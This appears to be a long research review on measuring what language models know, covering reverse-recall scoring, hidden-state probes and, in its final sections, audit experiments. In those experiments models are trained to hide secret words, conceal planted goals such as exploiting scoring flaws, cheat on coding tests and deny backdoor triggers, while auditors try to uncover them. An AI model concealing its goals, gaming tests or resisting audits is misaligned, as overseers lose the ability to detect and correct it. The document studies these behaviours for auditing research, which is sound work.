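### Two-way link or forward lookup

WikiProfile's overall multiple-choice scores can't distinguish between these explanations. A Wikipedia page usually opens with its subject's name, so the options for a reverse question are mostly names that came first in the text. Lin and colleagues' models succeeded on questions with this kind of option, though they showed no sign of a two-way link.

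The theory suggests a fact-by-fact test that compares a model's forward recall with its reverse choice, and the benchmark contains the questions needed for it. If a model chooses correctly on a fact it can't recall forwards, it could have a two-way link, or a forward link strong enough to confirm an answer but too weak to produce one. Facts whose page gives a description before the name would provide a further check.

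Under both explanations, the weights contain the fact but the reverse question alone doesn't retrieve it. A reworded question or more samples might bring out the name if the link runs both ways, but if it runs only forward, someone or something has to supply the name first. Berglund and colleagues' log-probabilities for invented celebrities favour the forward-only explanation, because the description made the right name no more likely than a random one. In deployed models, the right explanation probably varies from fact to fact, depending on whether the training text stated the fact in both orders.

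### What thinking recovers

Thinking helped models most on the hardest questions. Among the facts GPT-5 had encoded, thinking raised reverse recall by 19 points and forward recall by 12, narrowing the gap from nine points to two. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20.1 points on facts from little-read pages and 11.3 on facts from popular ones.

More varied answers could explain part of such a gain, since a model that tries more names will sometimes guess the right one. But more varied guessing should not make a model correct more consistently. Calderon and colleagues found that models trained to think gave the right answer in most or all of their eight attempts more often than before. When they only prompted the larger Gemma 3 models to reason first, the models were more likely to get at least one answer right but less likely to be right every time.

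In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied why thinking helps models answer simple factual questions that need no chain of reasoning. They tested three models that can answer with thinking on or off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. For each of two sets of 1,000 factual questions, they estimated the chance that at least one of k sampled answers was correct, for k up to 100. Thinking raised this chance in every comparison and sometimes nearly doubled it. Repeated sampling without thinking therefore missed many correct answers that the same model could produce with thinking on.

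Part of the benefit of thinking came from extra computation. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the phrase "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on single answers rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. A single copy of the phrase helped less. On one of the sets, performance improved up to about 2,000 tokens of filler, then declined, and never reached the level achieved with real thinking.

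Related facts accounted for most of the rest. The researchers extracted the facts the model had recalled while thinking, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the model the remaining list with thinking turned off. This recovered most of the improvement.

The model's thinking also tended to list candidate answers, which may explain why thinking reduces the gap on reverse questions. Once a model has written "Tom Cruise" as a possible son, it can recall his mother's name and match it to the name in the question. This would turn the reverse question into a multiple-choice question with options the model generated. Neither study tests this explanation, and the filler experiment shows that thinking can help without naming any candidates. A further experiment could check whether thinking recovers reverse answers mainly when the right name appears among the candidates.

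Thinking can also lead a model to a wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues found that thinking that contained invented facts was substantially more likely to end in a wrong answer. In four of Lin and colleagues' finetuned models, writing down a fact before answering lowered multiple-choice scores on name-first facts tested in the reverse direction, from 65–72% to 33–60%.

Even when a model thinks before answering, its score can understate what it can recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that models that reason well about mathematics don't do their best reasoning by default when they need to recall a fact. The study compared four such models with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step, and found that further training with rewards for correct answers could improve their recall.

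### One hundred facts, scored six ways

An invented example shows how far apart these scores can be. Suppose an evaluator has 100 facts of the form "catalyst A speeds up reaction B", and that the training text names the catalyst first. The evaluator wants to know whether someone who has a reaction in mind could get the name of the catalyst. The model has learned the facts as follows:

- It can recall 30 facts in both directions, because other texts gave them in the opposite order.
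- It can recall 40 facts only in the forward direction.
- It can reproduce 20 facts only when given the original passage.
- It never learned the remaining 10.

Suppose also that thinking lets the model answer the reverse question for 16 of the 40 forward-only facts and 4 of the 20 facts that depend on a passage. It never guesses the answer to an open question correctly. On multiple-choice questions, it looks up each option in the forward direction and guesses when that fails.

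| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| Original passage up to the answer | 90 |
| Forward question | 70 |
| Reverse question | 30 |
| Reverse question with thinking | 50 |
| Reverse question with four options | 77.5 |
| The same, corrected for chance | 70 |

The multiple-choice score comes from 70 successful lookups and an expected 30 × ¼ = 7.5 lucky guesses. The usual correction for chance subtracts the guessing rate and rescales the result:

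(0.775 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.70.

The correction removes the lucky guesses but not the forward lookups, so the corrected score of 70 equals the forward score. The model can name only 30 of the catalysts from the reaction alone if it answers without thinking first. If the evaluator wants to know what the model can tell someone who has no candidates in mind, 30 is the right figure for a model that answers this way, and 70 is a large overestimate.

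If the training text had instead named the reaction first, the evaluator's question would be the forward one, and the model would answer 70 of the 100 correctly when asked without options. If the model still relied on names in multiple-choice questions, as Lin and colleagues' models did, it would choose correctly on the 30 facts it had learned in both orders and guess on the rest. With four options, its raw score would be 47.5, or 30 after correcting for guessing. The corrected score would then miss 40 of the 70 facts the model can state without options.

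A model's score also depends on the rule for combining repeated answers. Suppose a model gives the right name in 10% of its attempts. Under Berglund and colleagues' rule of at least one success in ten, it has a 65% chance of being credited with the fact. Under Calderon and colleagues' rule of more than half of eight, the chance is about 0.04%. The stricter rule is better for deciding whether users can rely on an answer, and the looser one for deciding whether a persistent user who can check answers could get the right one.

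### What a hazard evaluator can conclude from a low score

Hazard evaluations test whether a model can provide dangerous information, such as facts that would help someone make a weapon. None of these studies used dangerous facts, but the same problems would arise with them. If the catalysts were dangerous, the reverse score of 30 on its own would show that the model named the catalyst for 30 of 100 reactions when asked in that form with thinking off. It would not show that the model lacked the other 70 facts, or that a user couldn't get them.

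In the example, a user who turned thinking on would get 50 of the catalysts. A user with a list of all candidate catalysts could ask the forward question about each one and recover 70. Someone who had the passages leading up to the answers could recover 90, though they might already have the documents. The danger of a stored fact therefore depends partly on what the user can supply.

A low score is stronger evidence when other tests also give low scores. If the model still fails when it is asked forward questions, when it can think before answering, when it is sampled many times, when it is given the original passage, and when it has been finetuned on questions about other facts, it probably hasn't stored the fact in any form an ordinary user could reach.

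Refusals need separate treatment. Calderon and colleagues leave unattempted answers out of their formula, so a model that declines seven times and answers correctly once gets a perfect score of 1 / (1 + 0). This makes sense for measuring knowledge, because a model can refuse to give a fact it has. A benchmark that marks refusals as wrong would give the same model one out of eight, which would understate what it knows. A hazard evaluator can't tell from either score alone that the model has the answer and usually withholds it.

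High scores can mislead too. A model may score well on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge because the options contain the names that a real user would need the model to provide. Such a score shows that the model can help someone check candidate names, but not that it can suggest them.

### What evaluators should report

Profiling a leading model on all of WikiProfile costs about $500, according to Calderon and colleagues, and leaving out the multiple-choice questions makes it substantially cheaper. Testing in several ways is therefore affordable for most evaluations. A report on what a model knows should include:

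- separate scores for forward and reverse questions, with the reason for believing that the training text used that order
- scores for open questions alongside any multiple-choice score, since correcting for chance does not remove forward lookup
- scores with thinking on and off, and the instructions the model received
- the number of attempts at each question and the rule for counting a success
- the number of refusals, apart from the wrong answers
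- for facts that the model fails to give, the result of a test with the original passage, where the evaluator has it

Evaluators should also publish the results for each fact. Two models may both score 70% forwards and 50% in reverse, but one may recall forwards every fact it recalls in reverse, while the other recalls many facts in only one direction. Evaluators need the individual results to tell whether a model chooses correctly on facts it can't recall, or whether thinking recovers facts it had already encoded.

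Evaluators should conclude no more than their test measured. If they asked only reverse questions with thinking off, they would overstate the result by writing "The model does not know which catalysts speed up these reactions." It would be more accurate to write "For 30 of the 100 facts, the model named the right catalyst in most of its eight attempts when given the reaction, with no answer options and thinking off."

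## Scoring answers from the hidden states of deployed models

An evaluator who has a model's weights can examine its hidden states as well as its answers. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues used this access to test whether three open models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B) contain more factual knowledge than their outputs show.

### Ranking 1,000 answers to each question

Their measure of knowledge depends on a scoring method, which uses the model to give a number to any proposed answer. They pair every correct answer to a question with every plausible wrong one, and calculate

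K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs.

A method that ranks at random gets a K of about 0.5. A stricter measure, K*, equals 1 if the method ranks every pair correctly and 0 otherwise. The formal definition averages K over all wordings of a question, but the experiment used only one wording per question.

External scoring methods use only the probabilities that the model gives to tokens. Gekhman and colleagues tested three:

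- the probability that the model generates the answer
- the same probability adjusted for the answer's length
- P(True), for which they show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is correct, and record the probability of the letter that stands for "correct"

The paper's internal method is a linear probe on the hidden state after the model has read the question and the answer. The paper reports hidden knowledge if the probe's average K exceeds that of the best external method by a statistically significant margin.

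The questions came from Wikidata, a public database, and asked who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product, or which label represents a musician. Each question has only one answer, which is hard to guess. Each model had about 1,700 test questions. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question from the model, which gave them wrong answers that the model itself produced. For 64% of questions, the samples didn't include Wikidata's answer, so the researchers added it. Another language model marked the answers, and a hand check of 1,080 of them suggested it was over 99% accurate.

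Each probe was trained on 2,000 other questions that the model could answer, with one correct and one wrong answer to each. If the probes had been trained on whatever the model happened to answer, most correct answers would have come from questions it knew and most wrong ones from questions it didn't. A probe might then have learned to detect familiar questions instead of correct answers.

The probe had a higher average K than the best external method for every model and every kind of question. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. P(True) was always the best external method, and for Llama it came much closer to the probe than the other two methods did. Models can therefore classify answers as correct even when they are unlikely to generate them, and an evaluator can measure much of this difference without reading hidden states.

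Gekhman and colleagues' definition of hidden knowledge requires the internal method to outperform every possible external one, but they tested only three external methods. They also trained the probe on labelled answers but used the external scores without training. A trained combination of output probabilities might narrow the gap between internal and external methods, though a better probe might widen it.

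### Which company makes the Volvo B58?

One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma's scores for six answers were as follows.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Adjusted for length | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
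| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 = 0.375 | 2/8 = 0.25 | 5/8 = 0.625 | 8/8 = 1 |

Two correct and four wrong answers make eight pairs. With P(True), "Volvo Buses" scores higher than three wrong answers and ties with the fourth, "BMW Group", while "Volvo" scores higher than two, so K is 5/8. K doesn't count ties. Counting each tie as half would raise K to 0.69, so the rule puts P(True) at a disadvantage if it often gives two answers the same score.

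The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, but this is weaker evidence than a K of 1 suggests. Even its highest score, for "Volvo Buses", is below 0.5, so it would reject all six answers if it had to classify each as right or wrong. A random ranking would put both correct answers on top one time in 15. The correct answers also share the word "Volvo" with the question, so a method that favoured shared words would get a K of 1 too. Gekhman and colleagues removed questions that contained the full correct answer, but this one contains only part of it. The averages over many questions are much better evidence.

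### Correct answers that never appeared

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never generated it. The share falls to 7.2% when counting only cases where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%.

The probe therefore ranked the correct answer first for about one in six of the questions where no sampled answer was correct. This would rarely happen by chance, because the lists of wrong answers were long. For questions about spouses, the published totals imply roughly 220 different answers per question.

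A model may be able to produce an answer that never appeared in 1,000 samples. An answer with a probability of 0.3% would be missing from 1,000 samples about 5% of the time. The samples also came from a single prompt, without thinking, and the later experiments found that thinking can produce correct answers that repeated sampling misses.

Gekhman and colleagues also used the probe to improve the models' answers, by choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest. Average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%, a relative gain of 12%. The samples included a correct answer for 44.3% of questions, and the probe ranked one first in a little over half of those cases. Accuracy reached 32.0% when the researchers added the missing correct answers to the samples, but a user who didn't know the answers couldn't do this.

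The models with the largest gaps in K didn't gain the most accuracy. Gemma had the largest gap, but its accuracy only rose from 22.7% to 23.7%. Llama had the smallest gap, and its accuracy rose from 22.1% to 25.4%. K counts every pair a method ranks correctly, including pairs far down the list, whereas accuracy depends only on which answer ranks first.

### Recognition is not recall

Gekhman and colleagues say that a model "perfectly knows" an answer that the probe ranks first, and compare the model's failure to generate it to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. But the probe can only score answers it is given, so it tests recognition and can't produce a name itself.

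As in the toy memory, such a probe can succeed through forward lookup. It could rank Tom Cruise first as Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son even if the model could never retrieve his name from the question alone. This ranking would be evidence of hidden knowledge in the sense that the weights contain the fact, but it wouldn't show that the model had retrieved the name without help.

Forward lookup can't explain the whole result, though. The probe did better than P(True), which could benefit from the same lookup because it also shows the model the proposed answer. Either the model fails to use some of what it has computed when it judges the answer, or the probe relies on clues that have little to do with the fact.

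The researchers also didn't sort their questions by the order in which the training text gave the facts. Most of the questions were probably forward, since an article about a novel usually names the novel before its author. The order is harder to guess for married couples, as either person's article may mention the other. The 7.2% may therefore consist mostly of forward facts that the question failed to retrieve. The figure doesn't show how often models recognise the answers to reverse questions that they can't answer.

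### An experiment with facts taught in one order

Researchers could settle this by running the same probe on a model whose training order they control. They could, for example, invent 2,000 people with 50 first names, so that 40 people share each name, and give each person a unique description, such as a film they directed. The training text would state a quarter of the facts with the name first, a quarter with the description first and a quarter in both orders. For the remaining quarter, it would mention the names and descriptions only separately.

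The researchers would then run two probes on reverse questions about the name-first facts. One would read the hidden state at the end of the question, before any name appears, and predict the person's first name, which guessing would get right 2% of the time. Many people share each first name, so the researchers could train this probe on some people and test it on others. They should train it on facts taught in both orders, since the model is most likely to retrieve the name for those.

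Like Gekhman and colleagues' probe, the other probe would read the question and a full name together and rank the correct name against wrong ones from the same set.

| What the model has learned | Probe on the question alone | Probe with the name shown |
|---|---|---|
| A link from name to description only | At chance | Above chance |
| Links in both directions, though it fails to give the name | Above chance | Above chance |
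| No link between the two | At chance | At chance |

To check that the probe wasn't relying on the names themselves, the researchers could train a second model on the same names and descriptions, paired differently. A probe that reads the learned facts should then give higher scores to the new pairs.

The description-first facts would also be useful. When training had put the description before the name, Lin and colleagues' models chose at random when given the name and four descriptions. A probe that could identify the right description from the hidden states would have found a link that the models' choices did not show. The comparison should also include P(True), to check whether the link appears in the model's output probabilities.

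The probes on synthetic biographies come closest to this experiment, but they tested whether a name retrieves its attributes, with no candidate answer in the input. Until someone runs the full comparison, the results from deployed models can't show how much of the probe's success depends on having the candidate answer in the input.

### What else a probe may detect

A probe may succeed because the right answer sounds plausible. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) tested for this with 1,200 logic puzzles. For each puzzle, they gave a small Qwen3 model a list of premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. The model answered yes every time, although half of the conclusions were false.

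A linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct item scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Without the probe, the difference between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" gave an AUC of 0.887. The model favoured "yes" so strongly that it gave that answer even when this difference was at its lowest. Correcting this bias with a single number, fitted on other puzzles, raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's AUC was only 0.008 higher than that of the model's own scores.

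Most of the apparently hidden information was therefore available in the output probabilities. This doesn't undermine the result from *Inside-Out*, because K compares the scores for different answers, so a general bias towards "yes" doesn't affect it. In that comparison, P(True) was as free of this bias as Villuri and colleagues' corrected scores, and the probe still did better than P(True).

Another control, which showed the model only the conclusion, is more of a problem. The probe's AUC was still 0.817, compared with 0.962 with the premises. The model couldn't have checked the logic, so the probe must have relied on how plausible the conclusion sounded. For false conclusions that used the same words in swapped roles, the AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. The probe could therefore detect whether a conclusion followed, but the overall score also reflected plausibility.

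The prompts for these puzzles contained everything the model needed, so the answers didn't depend on stored facts. But factual questions need a similar control, in which the probe sees a candidate answer without its question or with a different question. In *Inside-Out*, the correct training examples were the models' top answers, while the wrong ones came from sampling at high temperature, which makes unusual outputs more likely. A probe could have learned partly to prefer well-formed, typical names. Gekhman and colleagues reduced this risk by using wrong answers that the model had generated instead of made-up ones, and they point out that ranking answers to the same question is harder than classifying unrelated statements. A probe that only detected the model's uncertainty about a question could not rank the answers to it. However, they did not test whether the problems their training method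 was meant to avoid occur in their data.

Probes also have a bigger advantage on some questions than on others. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compared a score based on hidden states with P(True) in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model. The two did about equally well on three standard datasets, where the hidden-state score reached 0.91–0.97 and P(True) reached 0.93–0.95. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to attract common misconceptions, the hidden-state score reached 0.93 and P(True) only 0.48. The paper attributes this gap to the model confidently asserting the misconceptions, so that its output probabilities reflect what it believes instead of what is true. But if the model believes the misconceptions, it is odd to credit it with hidden knowledge of the truth. The hidden-state method may have learned from its labels to recognize popular misconceptions.

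If a probe detects truth, it should also work on kinds of statements it wasn't trained on. Levinstein and Herrmann found that supervised probes trained on ordinary true and false statements didn't transfer reliably to negated ones (*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, 2024). A probe can therefore be accurate on held-out facts and still depend on the form of the sentence. Gekhman and colleagues trained and tested their probes on the same four kinds of question, so their main results don't show whether the probes would work on other kinds.

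### Predicting success from the question alone

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes that read only a model's hidden states for the question and predicted whether the model would answer correctly. Predicting one model's success from another model's hidden states worked about as well in most cases. On about 80% of factual questions, both models were right or both were wrong, so a probe could do well by detecting which questions are hard for any model.

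Ashuach and colleagues looked for a signal specific to each model by examining questions that only one of two models answered correctly. On factual questions, a model's own hidden states predicted its success better than the other model's did, but they found no such advantage in mathematics. This suggests that a model's hidden states contain some information about whether that model has retrieved a fact.

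However, the signal was weak. The reported differences imply AUCs of only about 0.50 to 0.57 for the models' own states on these questions, averaged over layers. The comparison also puts the other model at a disadvantage, because its own result on each question is always the opposite of the result the probe has to predict.

Even a strong signal of this kind would not show whether the model lacks a fact or has stored it but did not retrieve it, because the model fails to answer correctly in both cases.

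### Facts that appear once in the training data

Ye and colleagues could check their questions against OLMo 2's training data. They wrote multiple-choice questions about entities named in it, including some that appeared exactly once. They found that models encode rare facts with 84% separability but express them only 54% of the time.

These two figures measure different things. The 54% is the accuracy of the smallest model, which has 7 billion parameters. The 84% is the average score a probe gave to correct answers, so a probe that gave every answer 0.84, right or wrong, would get the same figure. A fairer comparison uses another of their probes, which scores the four options separately and picks the highest. It was correct 75.7% of the time.

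Even this lead doesn't show that the model had stored the facts. Ye and colleagues also tested the models on events that happened after OLMo 2's release. The table shows the multiple-choice accuracy of the model and the probe before the researchers removed questions that any of the models could answer.

| Parameters | Rare facts: model | Rare facts: probe | Later events: model | Later events: probe |
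|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 53.6% | 75.7% | 47.5% | 67.1% |
| 13 billion | 60.9% | 77.5% | 52.6% | 74.8% |
| 32 billion | 68.2% | 79.4% | 60.5% | 75.0% |

In the two larger models, the probe's lead was bigger on events too recent for the models to have learned about in training than it was on rare facts. Older knowledge or clues in the options may have helped with some questions about these events. On a separate set of recent news questions, the lead was smaller, at 4 to 13 percentage points. The probe is probably better than the model at using plausibility to choose an answer, at least on some questions, so its lead on rare facts can't all count as hidden knowledge.

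The researchers' scoring may also exaggerate the difference. They averaged the model's accuracy over 11 answers, ten of them sampled at random, whereas the probe always picked its highest-scoring option. With rare facts, the smallest model gave its most common answer only 74% of the time. Comparing the probe with that answer, or with the model's own probabilities for the four options, would separate a failure to express knowledge from random variation.

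The check against the training data is still useful because it separates questions whose answers the model has had a chance to learn from those it hasn't. A probe's lead would be better evidence of stored knowledge if it were much larger on the first kind. The check doesn't record the order in which the text states each fact, but researchers could find that order in the same data and sort the questions by direction.

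### Whether the model uses what a probe reads

To test whether the model uses what the probe detects, researchers could remove the direction that the probe reads. If w is a vector of length 1 in that direction, they replace the hidden state h with

h′ = h − (w·h)w,

so that the probe's direction no longer distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones. If P(True) then got worse at ranking answers, and removing a random direction had little effect, the model would probably have been using that information to judge them. If nothing changed, the model might not use the information, or it might have another copy that the change didn't remove.

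But the test could not show that the model uses the information to generate an answer, because the hidden state used in the test exists only after the model has read the candidate answer. To test generation, researchers would have to change the hidden states of the question and see whether the correct answer became more likely.

Gekhman and colleagues cite earlier work that made changes of this kind, altering hidden states to make models answer correctly where they had failed before. Villuri and colleagues describe a study by Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) that did something similar with multiple-choice questions, by aligning the part of the hidden state that encodes knowledge with the part that determines the answer. Success would show that such changes can affect the model's output, but researchers would still need to check that they hadn't simply supplied the answer or made the model favour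 plausible options. The probe results in *Masked by Consensus* and in Villuri and colleagues' study are correlational, as both papers acknowledge.

A simpler test is to try to get the model to produce the answers that the probe ranked first. Calderon and colleagues' encoding test could do this. An evaluator would take the questions for which the model never generated the correct answer, give the model the passage leading up to the answer, and check whether it could complete the passage. They would need to make sure the passage didn't give the answer away, and to compare the results with questions where the probe had ranked the correct answer low.

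If the model completed many more of the passages for answers the probe had ranked first, the probe would be finding stored facts that the right context can bring out. The model seems to recognise the answers in the 7.2%, but an evaluator can't count them as stored facts without such a test.

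## Audit experiments: models with planted secrets, triggers and locked abilities

When a probe favours an answer that a deployed model never gives, researchers have no record of whether the model stored the fact. In audit experiments, they remove this uncertainty by training a model to hold something they have chosen, such as a secret word, a hidden goal or a trigger for bad behaviour. They usually also train the model not to reveal it. An auditor, who may be a person or another language model, then tries to find it.

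An audit can fail because the model withholds the secret or because the auditor's question never retrieves it, as often happens with triggers.

### Three kinds of secret

The model that denied knowing its user's gender belongs to one of three families that Cywiński and colleagues trained. Models in the second family play a guessing game. Each gives hints about one secret word, such as "gold", but never writes it, and the word appears nowhere in its training conversations. Models in the third family, based on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, receive an extra instruction in their prompts, written in a simple code called Base64. They follow the instruction, which might be to reply in Polish or to use only capital letters, but refuse to reveal it.

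All three families had learned to use their secrets. On tasks that required the secret, they did about as well as unmodified models that had it in the prompt.

The auditor was a smaller language model that was told what kind of secret to look for. It received one prompt and the reply, sometimes with extra evidence. It had one guess at the secret word and one at the user's gender, where a random guess is right half the time. It had five guesses at the coded instruction. GPT-4 rated how close each of those five was, and Cywiński and colleagues kept the highest rating. The figures for the coded instruction are similarity ratings, while the others are percentages of correct guesses.

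| Prompt | Extra evidence | Secret word | Coded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | None | 42.1 | 23.7 | 51.8 |
| Ordinary request | Hidden states | 85.1 | 48.8 | 85.4 |
| Direct demand for the secret | None | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Direct demand for the secret | Hidden states | 4.1 | 52.2 | 87.0 |
| Direct demand for the secret | A text for the model to continue | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

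Each figure comes from the best method of its kind for that secret. This overstates how well the hidden-state methods would work in practice, because the best one varied by secret and an auditor wouldn't know in advance which to trust. One of them, the logit lens, applies the model's final output step to a hidden state from a middle layer and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Another uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state into a small number of active features, and gives the auditor descriptions of those features.

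The most successful methods had the model continue a text that someone else had begun, instead of answering a question as an assistant, and they didn't examine its internals. Training to keep a secret seems to affect mainly the model's replies as an assistant, so the model often reveals the secret when it writes something else. These disclosures are strong evidence that it was withholding the coded instruction and the user's gender.

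### When a refusal does not retrieve the secret

In tests on the secret-word models, the auditor used the hidden states to name the word 85.1% of the time when the model was giving hints, but at most 4.1% of the time when the model was asked for the word directly. The weights were the same in both tests. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse without accessing its secret, so the word is present in the hidden states in only a fraction of replies to direct requests.

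Whether a model withholds a secret or fails to retrieve it can therefore depend on the prompt. A model that is hinting at "gold" has retrieved the word and is withholding it, but the same model may not have retrieved the word when it refuses to play. If an auditor asks for the secret directly and then searches the hidden states, those states may be the least likely to contain it.

Refusals don't always make a secret this hard to find. The auditor identified the user's gender from the hidden states about equally often on both kinds of prompt. The text-continuation methods failed on the secret word for a different reason. Finetuning had strongly suppressed that one English word, and the methods did notably better when Cywiński and colleagues asked for it in another language.

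A secret can also become unrealistically easy to find if the model trains on too little unrelated material. In an earlier draft of the study, the training data for the secret-word and gender models included no unrelated conversations. This biased the models' hidden states towards the secret, and methods that read those states worked far better on the secret word than they should have. The final models trained on ten times as much unrelated chat as secret-related material.

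### Models that describe hidden states

Newer tools use one language model to describe the hidden states of another. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer questions about vectors taken from the model under audit. The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder token for each vector v, and the researchers add the vector to the oracle's own hidden state h at that token:

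h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|,

where |h| and |v| are the lengths of the two vectors. The scaling makes the added vector as long as the state it joins. The auditor can then ask in plain English which word the model is hiding.

Although the oracle had never trained on hidden states from a finetuned model, it named the secret word 21% of the time on direct demands, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading hidden states. The hidden states behind some refusals therefore contained traces of the word that earlier tools had missed. On the coded instruction, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the earlier methods and over 95% for text continuation.

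Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained Qwen models to keep five secret words. Some models gave hints, while others learned to refuse. When a hint-giving model was giving a hint, an oracle named the word 93% of the time. The researchers also averaged the difference between a secret-keeping model's hidden states and the original model's. This average pointed clearly to the secret word during hints, but during refusals and replies to unrelated questions, it sometimes identified the word no better than a comparison with shuffled labels. This supports the explanation that a model retrieves its secret mainly when it has a use for it.

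In the same study, linear probes identified the secret word almost perfectly on every kind of prompt, but this result is misleading because hidden states from the same finetuned model appeared in both the training and test data. Bersia and Gaintseva point out that a probe could have learned to recognise which copy of the model produced a state, without detecting the word.

An audit can also fail because of the oracle. In one group of hint-giving models, an oracle trained on hidden states from the original model named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on models with other secret words named it 71% of the time, and an oracle trained on a model with the *same* secret word named it 35% of the time. A probe could still read the word inside this last oracle, so the oracle had received the information but had learned not to report it. An auditor who trains an oracle on the suspect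 model may therefore make the oracle worse at finding that model's secret.

In a natural language autoencoder, one model describes a hidden state in words and another tries to rebuild the state from the description (*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). The two train together to make the rebuilt state as accurate as possible. Researchers already use these tools to audit models before release. While training Claude Opus 4.8, for example, they found cases in which the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor the output mentioned.

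The planted secret words can be used to check these descriptions. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, across twelve secret-word models, the descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of token positions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) described the difference between each secret-word model's hidden states and those of its original, and recovered the word for most models. But a description can contain the word even if the tool didn't read it from the hidden state, because the tool may have reconstructed the surrounding text and inferred the word from the hints in it.

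Karvonen and colleagues also tested oracles on facts that no one had trained the model to hide. They finetuned models on 100 invented people, with 500 texts about each person's favourite food, sport, country of origin and other attributes. The models could answer over 80% of open questions about these people. They then ran the models on only "My name is" and a person's name, and asked oracles about that person's attributes. For the three open models, the oracles were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for a model with no oracle training.

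Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was brittle, because the finetuned models did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the questions. Lin and colleagues' models had a similar weakness with answer options. But the prompt also gave the model little reason to retrieve anyone's favourite food. The oracle could be failing to read the fact, or the fact might not be in the hidden states. Running the oracle on the question "What is this person's favourite food?" and comparing its score with the original one would help to show which.

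### Auditing games and AuditBench

A hidden goal affects many of a model's replies, so auditors have more chances to notice it than they do with a single fact. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal this aim. Four teams of researchers then investigated the model without knowing its objective. They could use techniques such as searching the training data and examining features from a sparse autoencoder. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

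Human teams can't play the same game twice, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with a Claude model that questions the model being audited and can use extra tools. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The behaviours included flattering users, inventing citations and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the copies learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and half from documents that described it. The researchers then trained each copy not to admit its behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models to audit.

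The auditor submitted ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if at least one was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which used another model to write many varied text openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Letting the auditor write the openings itself brought no improvement, partly because it often didn't use the tool.

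How a suspect had learned its behaviour affected auditors' success more than most tools did. Averaged over all the tools, auditors succeeded 51.3% of the time with suspects that had learned from documents and had the weaker secrecy training, but only 22.2% of the time with suspects that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger secrecy training. For the second group, no tool raised the success rate more than 2.1 points above that of ordinary conversation.

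Different training texts may explain part of this gap. A document about a suspect states what it does, so the model has practised writing the answer the auditor wants. A demonstration might train the model to flatter users without necessarily training it to write "I flatter users". Sheshadri and colleagues report that the suspects often confessed before their secrecy training, which suggests that many could describe their behaviour. But after the same secrecy training, models trained on demonstrations confessed less often than those trained on documents, perhaps partly because they were less able to describe what they did.

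Auditors also missed behaviours when their tools had found relevant evidence. For a suspect that cheated on programming tasks by writing in the expected test results, the sparse autoencoder found features for competitive programming problems. The auditor then asked general questions about puzzles and code but never tested for cheating. An audit can therefore fail because of the auditor's reasoning, even when the model's hidden states contain useful evidence. Results from the newest tools are more encouraging. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that auditing agents equipped with these autoencoders outperformed others at investigating an intentionally misaligned model.

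### Asking a model for its own trigger

A backdoored model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in the prompt. To plant the backdoor, researchers train the model on prompts that contain the trigger, followed by the bad behaviour. Describing the behaviour and asking for the trigger is therefore a reverse question. It is especially hard because finetuning usually trains a model to predict only the replies, not the prompts, which contain the trigger.

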